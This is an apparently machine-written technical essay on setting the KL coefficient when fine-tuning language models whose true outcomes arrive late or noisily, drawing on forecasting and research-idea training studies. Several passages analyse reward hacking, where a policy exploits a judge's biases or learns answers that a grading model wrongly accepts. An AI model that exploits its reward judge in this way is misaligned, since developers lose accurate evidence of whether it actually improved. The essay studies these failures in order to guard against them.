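# Setting the KL coefficient when true outcomes arrive late and noisily

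## What the KL coefficient controls and what late outcomes take away

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to finish training a language model. The model writes an output, a program or a second model gives it a numerical score called the *reward*, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*, which is a probability distribution over the outputs it could give to a prompt. Developers usually keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the *reference model*, and subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy departs from it. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference model, multiplied by the *KL coefficient*, β. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model and gives the reward less influence.

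The anchor is needed because the reward is usually a *proxy reward*, a number available immediately that predicts or stands in for the *true outcome* developers care about. Developers normally set β by trying several values and checking the results against a measure they trust. For a model that forecasts events, judges research or makes long-horizon decisions, the only trustworthy measure may arrive months after training ends and be affected by chance and labelling errors. There is no established method for setting β in that case.

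Suppose a model proposes research ideas. The true outcome is each idea's influence on later work, which starts to show about a year after publication. A second model, the judge, learns from the citation counts of past papers which ideas tend to do well, and its scores serve as the proxy reward.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built nearly this system. They trained their judge on 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, with the more cited paper in each pair labeled. Each correct prediction received a reward of 1. This is an *outcome reward*, meaning a reward computed from something that has already happened. On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, all later than the training pairs, the judge with 4 billion parameters picked the more cited paper 80.9% of the time. The researchers tested each pair in both orders and gave credit only if both answers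 were right.

Tong and colleagues then trained the idea model. It wrote eight ideas for each prompt, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was its share of wins. Nobody carried out the ideas. Three large language models compared the larger trained model's ideas with ideas from the same model before training, and their majority vote favored the trained model in 81.5% of cases. These evaluators used the same prompt as the judge, a question about which paper would have the higher citation count, so the 81.5% is a second proxy. Tong and colleagues concede that it may not fully reflect the ideas' potential impact. They set β at 0.03 for the judge and 0.001 for the idea model, but they had no true outcome to check the idea model's value against.

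### The objective and its exact solution

Call the policy p and the reference model p₀. The *KL distance* between them is

KL(p, p₀) = the average of log[ p(y) / p₀(y) ] over outputs y drawn from p

KL is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. An output that the policy produces ten times as often as the reference model does contributes log 10, or about 2.3 nats, to the average. KL is usually estimated by sampling outputs from the policy, computing the log-probability of each under both models, and averaging the differences. Lambert (2026) describes this method, with code, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* points out that calling KL a "distance" is colloquial, because swapping the two distributions changes its value and so it is not a true metric. In the direction above, the penalty is heaviest when the policy favours outputs that have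 little probability under the reference model.

Training tries to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(p, p₀)

and the policy that does so has a closed form:

p_β(y) = p₀(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for output y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove that p_β is the best policy, we first divide the objective by −β, which turns the task into minimising the average of log[p(y)/p₀(y)] − r(y)/β. Moving the reward inside the logarithm makes the denominator p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). Dividing that denominator by Z gives the distribution p_β, and the quantity to minimise becomes KL(p, p_β) − log Z. Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the best p is p_β. The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution,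 control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) reports that the literature on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

Suppose that the idea model can propose only three ideas.

| | Reference model | Judge's reward | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Idea B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
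| Idea C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Average reward | 0.50 | | 1.06 | 1.59 |
| KL distance (nats) | 0 | | 0.30 | 1.06 |

At β = 1, the weight on idea C is 0.10 × e², or 0.74. The weights on A and B are 0.60 and 0.82, so the total is 2.15 and C's probability is 0.74 / 2.15, or 0.34. Only differences in reward matter, because a constant added to all three rewards cancels when the weights are divided by Z. The odds of C against A start at 1 to 6. Setting β = 1 multiplies those starting odds by e², while setting β = 0.5 multiplies them by e⁴, which raises them to about 9 to 1.

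A real training run may not reach p_β, for two reasons. First, a neural network may be unable to represent p_β exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that maximising the objective then means finding the available policy with the smallest KL divergence from p_β. Second, training stops after a finite number of steps. The coefficient determines the target policy, while the number of steps and the learning rate determine how far the policy moves toward it.

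### Why β means nothing without the scale of the reward

β appears in the formula only in the ratio r(y)/β, so doubling every reward in the table while keeping β at 1 gives exactly the policy in the last column. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) states the general rule that multiplying the reward and the KL coefficient by the same positive factor leaves the optimal policy unchanged. We therefore can't interpret a β of 0.05 from another paper until we know what a one-unit difference in reward means there. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), one model supplies the reward for training another, on a scale that the trainer can't observe. The paper concludes that no single coefficient can be calibrated in advance across pairs of models, and its method adjusts the coefficient during training instead.

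An important exception in practice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm that Tong and colleagues used. It samples a group of outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Doubling all the rewards then changes nothing, because the division undoes it. But dividing rewards by a standard deviation σ has the same effect as multiplying β by σ, so the anchor is in effect weaker on prompts where the rewards barely differ and stronger on prompts where they differ a lot. In a round-robin among eight ideas with a perfectly consistent judge, σ is about a third whether the ideas are nearly identical or very different.

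In theory, β = 0.001 on this scale barely anchors the policy, because the formula would multiply the odds of an idea by e¹⁰⁰⁰ for each standard deviation of reward. No training run reaches that distribution. With a coefficient this small, the policy stays near the reference model mostly because training is limited, so choosing when to stop is as much a part of setting the anchor as choosing β.

### The ordinary way to choose

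The usual procedure is a sweep, which means training at several values of β, scoring each resulting model on a trusted measure, and keeping the best. Adnan, Srun and Kuhn (2026) provide a small example in *From Evaluation to Optimisation*. They trained a coding model with 7 billion parameters to name the security weakness in a piece of Python code, using the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue arranged as a hierarchy. A wrong answer receives a smaller penalty if it is close to the right entry, and the reward is one minus that penalty, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The trusted measure was the total penalty on SVEN, a benchmark of 342 functions with human labels. Lower scores are better, and the model scored 753.2 before this training.

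Adnan and colleagues tried β at 0.04 and 0.02, with groups of eight and of sixteen outputs. After two passes over the training data (epochs), the smaller coefficient gave better (lower) results at both group sizes, with 584.3 against 614.1 for eight outputs and 546.2 against 570.1 for sixteen. The best configuration, with β at 0.02 and groups of sixteen, improved to 543.1 after its third epoch, then worsened to 642.1 after its fourth. Three configurations showed this kind of decline, but two others were still improving when training ended, so the paper's statement that every configuration improves and then degrades is slightly too strong.

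The choice of reference model mattered far more than β. Starting from a checkpoint that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning gave a penalty of 1450.5, compared with 690.6 for the plain model on the same data. The paper's explanation is that the KL term kept the policy close to a checkpoint already biased towards one common weakness. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reference model from that of the starting point, because both changed together.

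I would not read much into the second decimal of β here, or even the first.

Each figure comes from a single training run. At four epochs with groups of sixteen, the stronger anchor did worse than the weaker one (708.2 against 642.1), the opposite of an anchor's intended effect. Adnan and colleagues also set aside no validation data, so they chose the stopping epoch, group size and β by their scores on SVEN, the same benchmark on which they report the result. They acknowledge that this makes 543.1 optimistic, and offer the 690.6 from their default settings as a figure unaffected by this selection.

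If a trusted score is available, a sweep also reveals *overoptimisation*, where proxy reward keeps rising while the true outcome gets worse. Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimised model improves on the proxy even for new examples, but the proxy no longer tracks the goal. The late decline in the software study is closer to overfitting, as its authors call it, because the reward came from true labels rather than a learned judge.

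The three ideas in the table show how overoptimisation happens. Suppose idea C is worthless but the judge overrates it because its topic is fashionable, so the true values of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0. The average true value is 0.30 under the reference model, 0.38 at β = 1 and 0.27 at β = 0.5, while the judge's average score rises from 0.50 to 1.06 to 1.59. Someone who saw only the judge's scores would keep lowering β past the point near 1 where the average true value is highest.

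### What a delay of months removes

Adnan and colleagues scored seventeen trained checkpoints on SVEN. Put a year between each checkpoint and its score, and the procedure falls apart.

When outcomes arrive late, a team first loses the ability to compare runs. If it trains the idea model at four values of β, it can't say which value was best until people have turned ideas from all four runs into papers and the papers have had time to gather citations. The judge's scores can't replace those outcomes, because at the exact solution a smaller β never gives a lower average proxy reward. A team that chose β by proxy reward would therefore pick the smallest value it tried, whatever the true outcomes are. Scoring the runs with a different judge helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the judge used in training.

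Late outcomes also take away the signal to stop training. In the software study, one extra epoch raised the penalty from 543.1 to 642.1, and the benchmark showed this immediately. If the idea model worsens similarly between its third and fourth epochs, the team sees only a rising win rate.

Late outcomes also limit the team's chance to repeat experiments. A careful sweep of β starts with a coarse search, then searches the promising range more finely, then reruns the best setting with a different random seed. If each round takes a year, the sweep takes three, and by then the team will probably have moved to a new reference model, for which the old β may be wrong. The team can still monitor the proxy reward and the KL distance during training, and it still has the outcomes of older ideas.

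### Delay, noise and systematic error

The common complaint that "the reward is noisy" in tasks like this one conflates largely unrelated problems.

Delay without noise would leave a team with accurate labels for older ideas. If citations measured influence perfectly but took a year to appear, the team could train and calibrate on any idea more than a year old. It would still have to worry about whether last year's ideas resemble this year's.

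Random noise is error with no preferred direction, so it shrinks when averaged over enough ideas. For example, a good paper may come out in the same week as a better-known rival, or a database might miss some of its citations. Tong and colleagues treat a paper's citations in a given year as a draw from a probability distribution and define its impact as the sum of the expected yearly counts, which makes any actual count a noisy measurement. They also drop training pairs whose counts differ by fewer than 8 citations or by less than 30%, which removes many of the pairs that luck could have decided.

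Systematic error doesn't average out over more comparisons. A judge that overrates fashionable topics will keep overrating them, and training will move the policy towards them, as it did with idea C. Such error could enter the idea model's training in several ways. Tong and colleagues list one among the limits of their labels: some papers gather few citations at first and become influential much later, so using early counts in place of later ones turns delay into bias. The judge was also trained on the titles and abstracts of finished papers, but here it is used to rate proposals that nobody has tried. Tong and colleagues found that the judge still outperformed the untrained model by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points when both papers in a pair came from the same researcher or covered closely similar topics, but they add that such controls can't remove every bias in citation data.

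The judge failed 19.1% of the pairs from 2025. Some of these failures will come from luck in the citation counts, some from answers that flipped with the order of the papers, and some from the judge's own fixed preferences. Its 80.9% accuracy doesn't show how many came from each, because any mixture would give the same figure.

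## Why noisy outcomes and biased predictions need different anchors

Tong and colleagues trained two models whose rewards had different kinds of error. The judge was rewarded using citation counts, which depend partly on luck but which its output could not change. The idea model was rewarded using the judge's predictions, so it could earn reward either by producing better ideas or by learning what the judge overrates. Random errors in recorded outcomes weaken the reward, which is a reason to lower β, while a judge's fixed biases misdirect the reward, which is a reason to raise β.

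### Training on events that have already resolved

A developer can train a language model to forecast without waiting for outcomes by using events that have already happened but came after the model's knowledge cutoff. The developer gives the model a question and some news from before the event, then scores the model's predicted probability against the actual outcome. This removes the delay, but the scores are still noisy because outcomes depend partly on chance.

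The score is normally a *proper scoring rule*, meaning one that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. The most common is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, so the reward is the negative of the score. If the event's true probability is π, the expected reward is

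−(p − π)² − π(1 − π)

The second term comes from chance and doesn't depend on the forecast, so the best forecast is p = π. Averaged over many events that each have a 70% chance, a forecast of 0.7 scores −0.21 and a forecast of 1.0 scores −0.30. But on any single event the overconfident forecast will probably score better, because it gets 0 instead of −0.09 whenever the event happens.

Four recent projects trained language models this way. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to search a news archive and assign probabilities to the possible outcomes of events on Polymarket, a prediction market. They created 3,965 forecasting tasks from 1,028 resolved events by asking for forecasts on several dates before each event resolved. They set the KL coefficient to 0. On 230 later events, the Brier score improved from 0.731 before training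 (95% confidence interval 0.685 to 0.777) to 0.626 after (0.574 to 0.677). This version of the score adds up the squared errors over all possible answers, so it runs from 0 to 2. On FutureX, a second benchmark, the score improved from 0.612 to 0.528.

Ye and colleagues also retrained the same model with the recipe for OpenForecaster, a system that Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They kept the original KL coefficient of 0.005. The retrained model scored 0.765 on the 230 events, which is worse than the untrained model and barely better than the 0.771 from giving every answer the same probability.

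This can't be attributed to the anchor, because the OpenForecaster recipe also has a different reward, different questions and a peak learning rate ten times as high, and its training supplies the articles instead of letting the model search for them. Ye and colleagues think supplying the articles is the likely cause, since the retrained model made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained one. The same recipe did help on FutureX, where it improved the score from 0.612 to 0.583.

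In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 yes-or-no questions. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 (on a scale from 0 to 1). They give no KL coefficient in their account of the training.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same company, used 10,000 Polymarket questions, then added 100,000 generated by a language model. The KL coefficient started at 0.005, but the researchers reset the reference model to the current policy at the start of each outer iteration of training. A penalty of this kind slows the policy's drift, but after enough iterations the policy can be arbitrarily far from the original model with almost no penalty.

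| | Resolved outcomes | Reward | Best minus worst score | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 events | Brier, all answers | 2 | 0 |
| Chandak and colleagues | about 54,000 questions | correctness plus Brier | 3 | 0.005 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 to 110,000 questions | Brier | 1 | 0.005 at first, moving reference |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 5,120 questions | logarithm of the probability given to the outcome | 6.9 | not given |
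| Tong and colleagues, judge only | 720,341 pairs | 1 if correct | rescaled by GRPO | 0.03 |

The main experiments in all four forecasting papers keep β fixed, so they show that certain values are workable but not which is best. The values also aren't on the same scale, because a coefficient of 0.005 is a weaker anchor on a reward that spans 3 points than on one that spans 1.

Chandak and colleagues' experiments show how much the scale of the reward can matter. Their model writes a free-form answer along with its confidence. They first used a version of the Brier score in which an answer given with zero confidence earns 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, reported at 10% confidence, then earns only 0.01 on average. The trained model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding a full point for a correct answer raises the average reward for the same guess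 to 0.11, and 10% is still the best confidence to report. At β = 0.005, the exact solution multiplies the odds of the guess over "Unknown" by e² under the first reward and e²² under the second. When they added the point, "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

### Dividing by the standard deviation changes the forecast

The forecasting recipes in the table all leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. This division changes the strength of the anchor from prompt to prompt (see the previous section). In forecasting, it also changes the probability that the model learns to report.

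Suppose a model's forecasts for one question cluster closely around a value m. If the event happens, a slightly higher forecast would have scored better, by an amount proportional to 1 − m. If it doesn't happen, a slightly lower forecast would have scored better, by an amount proportional to m. Averaged over the two outcomes, the push on m is proportional to

π(1 − m) − (1 − π)m = π − m

which is zero when the forecast equals the true probability. GRPO draws several forecasts for the same question and scores them all against the same outcome. The spread of their scores is also proportional to 1 − m if the event happens and to m if it doesn't. Dividing by that spread cancels both factors, and the average push becomes proportional to

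π − (1 − π) = 2π − 1

Now m no longer appears, so for an event with a 70% chance, training pushes the forecast upward just as hard at 0.9 and 0.99 as at 0.7. The model therefore learns to treat any event that is more likely than not as certain.

This derivation assumes large groups of closely clustered forecasts. Ye and colleagues prove a more general result, for any number of possible outcomes. Their formula divides each outcome's true probability by the standard deviation of the scores under that outcome plus a small constant, then rescales the results to add up to one. The model is rewarded for reporting these altered probabilities, which can be sharper or flatter than the true ones, or favour the wrong outcomes. When Ye and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with and without the division, the division made the forecasts too sharp. The Brier and logarithmic scores both worsened,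 while the share of questions on which the model's top answer was right hardly changed.

In the 2025 experiments by Turtel and colleagues, 39.3% of the forecasts from standard GRPO were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, the figure was 7.9%. Both runs used a KL coefficient of 0.005 with a moving reference, which didn't prevent the overconfidence under standard GRPO. A larger β could have made the forecasts less extreme, but it would have compensated for a faulty reward that the developers could fix directly.

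### The case for no anchor, and the reply

A forecaster can't raise its reward by influencing an event that has already resolved. If the labels are right and the scoring rule is proper, the policy with the highest expected reward is also the best forecaster, and a KL penalty only keeps the model from reaching that policy.

An example shows roughly how large this error can be. Suppose the reference model's forecasts for some type of question follow a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the true probability is 0.7. Putting the expected Brier reward into the exact solution from the previous section gives another bell curve, centred on a weighted average of 0.5 and 0.7. The weight on the true probability is 0.01 / (0.01 + β/2). At β = 0.005, the weight is 0.8 and the average forecast is 0.66. At β = 0.04, the weight is a third and the average forecast is 0.57. More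 data doesn't remove this error, because it comes from the anchor.

Ye and colleagues set β to 0 but still restrained the policy by using a small learning rate, clipping each update, and choosing the final checkpoint by its performance on held-out events. Their result is good evidence that a forecaster can improve without a KL penalty.

1,028 outcomes is not many, and the 3,965 dated forecasts don't add independent ones, because all forecasts about the same event share one result. Extra dates do help. When Ye and colleagues kept only one date per event, the Brier score worsened from 0.626 to 0.668. But we can't tell from extra dates whether an event that happened was likely or a fluke.

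The events may also depend on one another. Chandak and colleagues note that Polymarket has a disproportionate number of questions about cryptocurrency prices, and a single crash could settle dozens of them. A model trained on outcomes from such a period might learn that prices rarely reach their targets, which could be false in the next period. Ye and colleagues chose a checkpoint using held-out events that closed in January and February 2026, inside the period that the training data covers, so those events would do little to reveal that the model had learned a pattern true only that winter. The final test is more reassuring because its events come from March to May.

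Repeated training on the same events is the clearest danger. Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained their model on each question once, in chronological order, because repeated passes led to severe overfitting. A model that has seen a question's outcome can learn the answer rather than how to forecast. *Future-as-Label* describes training on 5,120 questions in batches of 32, and its results come from a model labelled with 160 steps, which is one pass. The single pass probably helps explain why the run succeeded without a validation set or early stopping.

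Chandak and colleagues, however, made five passes over their data and still got a better forecaster. They had ten times as many questions as *Future-as-Label*, and 207 validation questions to guide their choices. The KL penalty may also have helped, but no experiment isolates its effect.

A fixed anchor also helps keep the text readable. After Turtel and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation, their model sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence or produced broken fragments. The original model would have given such text very little probability, so a penalty tied to that model would have discouraged it strongly. A penalty tied to a moving reference fades once the reference model starts producing such text too. The researchers instead used a scorer that subtracted reward for out-of-context foreign text, gibberish and missing explanations. When they trained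 on the larger dataset with these deductions, gibberish and extreme forecasts were less of a problem, though some broken sentences remained. Their best system took seven predictions per question and reached a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices.

The evidence supports starting with β at or near zero for a forecaster trained on resolved events. A team should focus on collecting more independent events, limiting the number of passes over the data and testing on a later period. If the text starts to degrade, a specific penalty for bad text reduces accuracy less than a KL penalty that also keeps the forecasts close to the old ones.

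### How much data an anchor saves

The theoretical argument that KL regularisation lets a model learn from fewer labels is correct, but the reduction is smaller than it first appears.

Recall that p_β is the policy that maximises expected reward minus β times KL distance. The proof in the previous section also shows that any other policy p falls short of this maximum by exactly β × KL(p, p_β). Now suppose the developer doesn't know the true rewards and has only estimates, each within w of the truth. Training to the optimum for these estimates produces a policy whose KL divergence from p_β is at most w²/(2β²), by a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma. The shortfall is therefore at most

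w² / (2β)

Without an anchor, the policy chooses whichever output has the highest estimated reward, and its shortfall can be as large as 2w.

With an anchor, the bound on the shortfall is proportional to w² rather than w. Averaging over n independent labels shrinks w roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so the bound falls roughly as 1/n with an anchor and only as 1/√n without one. At w = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the bound is 0.0125 with an anchor and 0.1 without one. Reducing the unanchored bound to 0.0125 would require making w eight times smaller, which takes about 64 times as many labels.

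But the two bounds measure different things. The first measures the shortfall in an objective that already includes a penalty for distance from the reference model. A developer who cares only about true outcomes must also count the reward lost to the anchor. If the best output has probability p₀ under the reference model, the anchor can reduce expected reward by up to β log(1/p₀). For p₀ = 0.1, adding this loss to w²/(2β) and choosing β to minimize the total gives about 2.1w, which is no better than the 2w without an anchor.

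If every output's reward is estimated equally well, these bounds give no reason to use an anchor. An anchor helps when the estimates get worse as the policy moves away from the reference model. This may happen with a judge that learned from published papers, since it may score ideas unlike those papers less accurately. It needn't happen when forecasts are scored against resolved events, because the outcome can be used to score any forecast, however unusual.

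### When some of the labels are wrong

Suppose a program rewards correct outputs with 1 and wrong outputs with 0, but random mistakes reverse a fraction q of its verdicts. A correct output now earns 1 − q on average, and a wrong one earns q. For any output,

expected noisy reward = q + (1 − 2q) × clean reward

The added q is the same for every output, so it has no effect on the best policy. The factor (1 − 2q) shrinks every difference in reward. Since only the ratio of reward to β matters, training on the noisy reward with coefficient β has the same solution as training on the clean reward with coefficient

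β / (1 − 2q)

If a fraction q of the verdicts are wrong, the anchor is stronger than the developer intended. It is 11% stronger at q = 0.05, twice as strong at q = 0.25, and five times as strong at q = 0.4. Multiplying β by (1 − 2q) gives the intended policy, so at q = 0.25 the developer would halve β.

The two kinds of mistake needn't be equally common. If the program accepts a fraction a of wrong outputs and rejects a fraction b of correct ones, the factor becomes 1 − a − b. While this is positive, training still favours correct outputs, but less strongly. At zero the reward carries no information, and below zero training favours wrong outputs.

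Lowering β restores the intended target but doesn't recover the information lost to noise. At q = 0.25, the difference between right and wrong is half as large, but the random variation in the labels is about the same, so it takes roughly four times as many labels to measure the difference equally well. A team with few outcomes may be better off leaving β unchanged and accepting a more cautious policy.

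GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation doesn't correct the shrinkage, and can make it worse. Suppose 10% of the outputs for a prompt are correct and each output's label is flipped independently with probability q = 0.25. The flips raise the average reward from 0.10 to 0.30 and the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.46. After the division, the average difference between a correct and a wrong output drops from 3.3 to 1.1. The anchor is therefore about three times as strong as with clean labels, when it would be twice as strong without the division. If a single error instead flips every label in the group, the standard deviation doesn't change and the anchor is still only twice as strong.

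In practice the correction can be small. Chandak and colleagues gave a separate model each source article along with the question, and the model's answers matched their labels 95% of the time. If we count every mismatch as a bad label, about 5% of correct answers go unrewarded. Wrong answers are rarely rewarded, because a free-form answer would have to match the mistaken label. The label errors therefore scale the correctness part of their reward by about 0.95, so a β of 0.005 acts like 0.0053, a difference too small to detect in a training run.

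### Why bad labels and bad luck affect forecasters differently

The rule above applies to rewards for being right or wrong. With a Brier reward, bad labels have another effect. If a random fraction q of events carry the wrong label, an event with true probability π appears to happen with probability

q + (1 − 2q)π

and the best forecast under training is this number, not π. At q = 0.05, the model learns to say 86% when the truth is 90%, and about 7% when the truth is 2%. The strength of the anchor doesn't change, because the Brier reward penalises distance from its target just as steeply as before. It simply has the wrong target. More events won't fix this, and neither will a different β.

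Unlike faulty labels, chance in the event itself doesn't change which forecast earns the highest average reward. When something with a 90% probability fails to happen, the label "no" is correct, and over many such events the average reward is still highest for a forecast of 90%. Developers who call both problems "label noise" may try to fix labelling errors by collecting more data from the same faulty source.

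In *Future-as-Label*, a frozen language model uses later news to label how each event turned out, and Turtel and colleagues discard events that it can't resolve with confidence. They argue that its mistakes add noise but don't create a reward that the forecaster can exploit, because the labelling model isn't shown the forecasts. They are right about exploitation, but they understate the harm from noise. Even random mistakes pull forecasts towards 50%, and one-sided mistakes are worse. If the labelling model misses one in ten events that did happen, perhaps because few outlets covered them, the forecaster learns to report 72% when the truth is 80%. Auditing a few hundred resolutions would reveal more about these errors than sweeping β.

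Resolved questions can also leak their answers. Chandak and colleagues found that over 40% of their selected questions contained the answer somewhere in the text, usually because the model that wrote them had already read the article. Training without removing these leaks made the forecaster worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the wording. They removed about 90% of the leaks by having a model rewrite or reject questions, then filtered out the rest by matching strings.

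Their system also uses a small language model during training to judge whether each free-form answer matches the true one, and the policy could in principle learn to write wrong answers that this model accepts. As a precaution, Chandak and colleagues used a different model for the final evaluation. The two models agreed on about 97% of answers, and manual checks found both accurate in at least 95% of cases. Most of the answers are names and places, which leave little room for persuasion, whereas a research proposal leaves much more.

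### Training against a judge

The 4-billion-parameter judge that Tong and colleagues used as the reward learned something from citations. Its accuracy rose from 58.1% to 77.3% on 1,000 pairs from the same period as the training data. A 30-billion-parameter judge reached 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4 Thinking, the best of the large models they tested. On papers from September to December 2025, the smaller judge was right 80.4% of the time. Those papers were all published after its base model came out, so it can't have memorized them.

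The judge that supplied the reward also predicts some related measures. It picked the paper with the better review scores in 79.4% of pairs from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It was much less accurate on preprints in biology, a field absent from its training data, where it scored 56.3%, up from 53.1% before training. The judge had to pick correctly with the two papers shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%, not 50%.

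Even the good results come from easier comparisons than those the judge made when it served as the reward. In the test pairs from 2025, the less cited paper had at most half the citations of the other, and in computer science and physics the difference was at least 32 citations. During the idea model's training, the judge compared eight proposed follow-ups to the same paper. These were probably much closer in quality, so accuracy on the test pairs is weak evidence of how well the judge ranked them.

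The larger problem is that the judge's reward for an idea is the sum of the idea's real merit and the judge's bias towards ideas of that kind. The exact solution divides this sum by β, so lowering β strengthens the effects of both merit and bias. If the judge gives a fashionable style 0.1 too much reward, this bias multiplies the odds of that style by e (about 2.7) at β = 0.1 and by about 7.4 at β = 0.05. A larger β limits the harm from bias but also gives up some of the real improvement. The best compromise depends on how well the judge's scores track merit as the policy changes, which the next section covers.

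Tong and colleagues did the reverse, setting β to 0.03 for the judge and 0.001 for the idea model. Both runs used GRPO with the division, so the coefficients are roughly comparable, and the anchor was about thirty times weaker for the idea model, which could exploit its reward.

The coefficient was so small that the short training run was probably the main limit on how far the idea model drifted. It made one pass over 4,000 seed papers (the papers it had to follow up) at a learning rate of 0.0000005. With a batch size of 128, that is about 30 batches if the batch size counts prompts, or about 250 if it counts individual ideas. A longer run with the same coefficient of 0.001 might therefore drift further.

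The reported gains don't establish whether the ideas improved. The larger idea model beat its untrained version in 83.0% of comparisons on seed papers published after its training period, and a 4-billion-parameter version did so in 76.0%. The larger model also won 54.2% of its comparisons with ideas from GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, up from about 30% before training. The same three models were the evaluators, so they judged their own ideas against the larger model's.

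Tong and colleagues tested these evaluators' majority vote on pairs from their citation benchmark, and it was right 84.4% of the time. That supports using the vote to compare published papers, but it doesn't show how the vote performs on text from a model trained with reinforcement learning to win this kind of comparison.

One of their control experiments gives more reason for doubt. They trained another copy of the idea model with a judge that hadn't been trained on citations. That copy beat the untrained model in 73.0% of comparisons, compared with 81.5% for the copy trained with the citation judge. Since 50% would be a tie, almost three quarters of the apparent gain came without any outcome data. The untrained judge may already have been decent at picking good ideas. Or language models may favor the same style of abstract, and both copies may have learned to write in it. We can't tell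 which from the win rates, because they would look the same in either case.

Tong and colleagues suggest that future work could implement some of the ideas. A useful test would include ideas from several checkpoints, because testing only the final model's ideas couldn't show whether an earlier checkpoint was better.

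## Predicting the KL distance at which true outcomes peak

A developer who can't wait for outcomes from several checkpoints has to predict which one would turn out best. This means predicting the *peak KL*, the KL distance at which the true outcome is best for a given proxy reward and training method. The developer could then stop training at that distance or choose a β that holds the policy there. Researchers have fitted curves that predict the peak from early measurements, but a small error in the fit moves the predicted peak a long way. The usual measures of a judge's quality, such as accuracy on held-out pairs, give little information about where the peak lies.

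### Random error alone gives no peak

The simplest model of a faulty judge is the true reward plus random error. Suppose that, across the reference model's outputs, the true reward follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The error follows a second bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, unrelated to the first. The exact solution multiplies each output's probability by exp(proxy reward / β). Doing this to a bell curve shifts its mean by its variance divided by β and leaves its width unchanged. The average true reward therefore rises to σ²/β and the average error to τ²/β. The KL distance is

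KL = (σ² + τ²) / (2β²)

and eliminating β gives

average true reward = σ × c × √(2 × KL)

where c = σ / √(σ² + τ²) is the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward.

The predicted true reward never falls as KL distance grows. If σ and τ are both 1, the average proxy reward is 2.83 and the average true reward is 1.41 at 2 nats. At 8 nats they are 5.66 and 2.83. The true gain is half the proxy gain at every distance, so more optimisation always helps.

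Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, proved the matching result for single outputs. An output's expected true reward is its proxy reward multiplied by σ²/(σ² + τ²), so it always rises with the proxy. The result also holds approximately for errors that aren't bell-shaped, provided they are small and bounded. True reward did fall in their experiments, so the errors there must have been of another kind. (Random errors with heavy tails, where huge overestimates are fairly common, can also cause a fall. The section on divergence budgets covers them.)

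The same formula converts a target distance into a coefficient. If the proxy reward has standard deviation s under the reference model, then β = s / √(2 × KL), so a target of 8 nats gives β = s/4. This assumes that rewards are normally distributed and that training runs long enough to reach the exact solution.

### What makes the true outcome turn down

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, wrote out the KL distance and the average true reward of the exact solution for any finite list of outputs, which is the calculation behind the table of three ideas earlier. (Their printed formula for true reward has a stray factor of 1/β.) Differentiating it shows when a peak occurs. As the anchor weakens and 1/β grows,

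rate of change of average true reward = covariance of true and proxy reward

where the covariance is over the current policy's outputs. Weakening the anchor a little shifts probability towards outputs that the judge scores above the policy's present average. The true reward rises if those outputs are also better than average, and peaks when they no longer are. In the bell-curve model the covariance stays at σ² for every β, which is why that model has no peak.

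Ideas A, B and C have true values 0, 1 and 0 and scores 0, 1 and 2. The covariance of true value and score equals B's probability times the difference between A's and C's probabilities. It reaches zero when A and C are equally likely, at β = 2 / log 6, or about 1.12. The true outcome peaks there, at a KL of 0.24 nats.

The judge's accuracy in this example depends on which outputs we test it on. It ranks A and B correctly but B and C wrongly. (We leave out the pair A and C because they have the same true value.) On pairs drawn from the reference model, where A is common and C is rare, the judge is right 86% of the time. Its accuracy is 50% on pairs from the policy at the peak and 10% on pairs from the policy at β = 0.5. Accuracy falls because training moves the policy toward outputs that the judge misranks.

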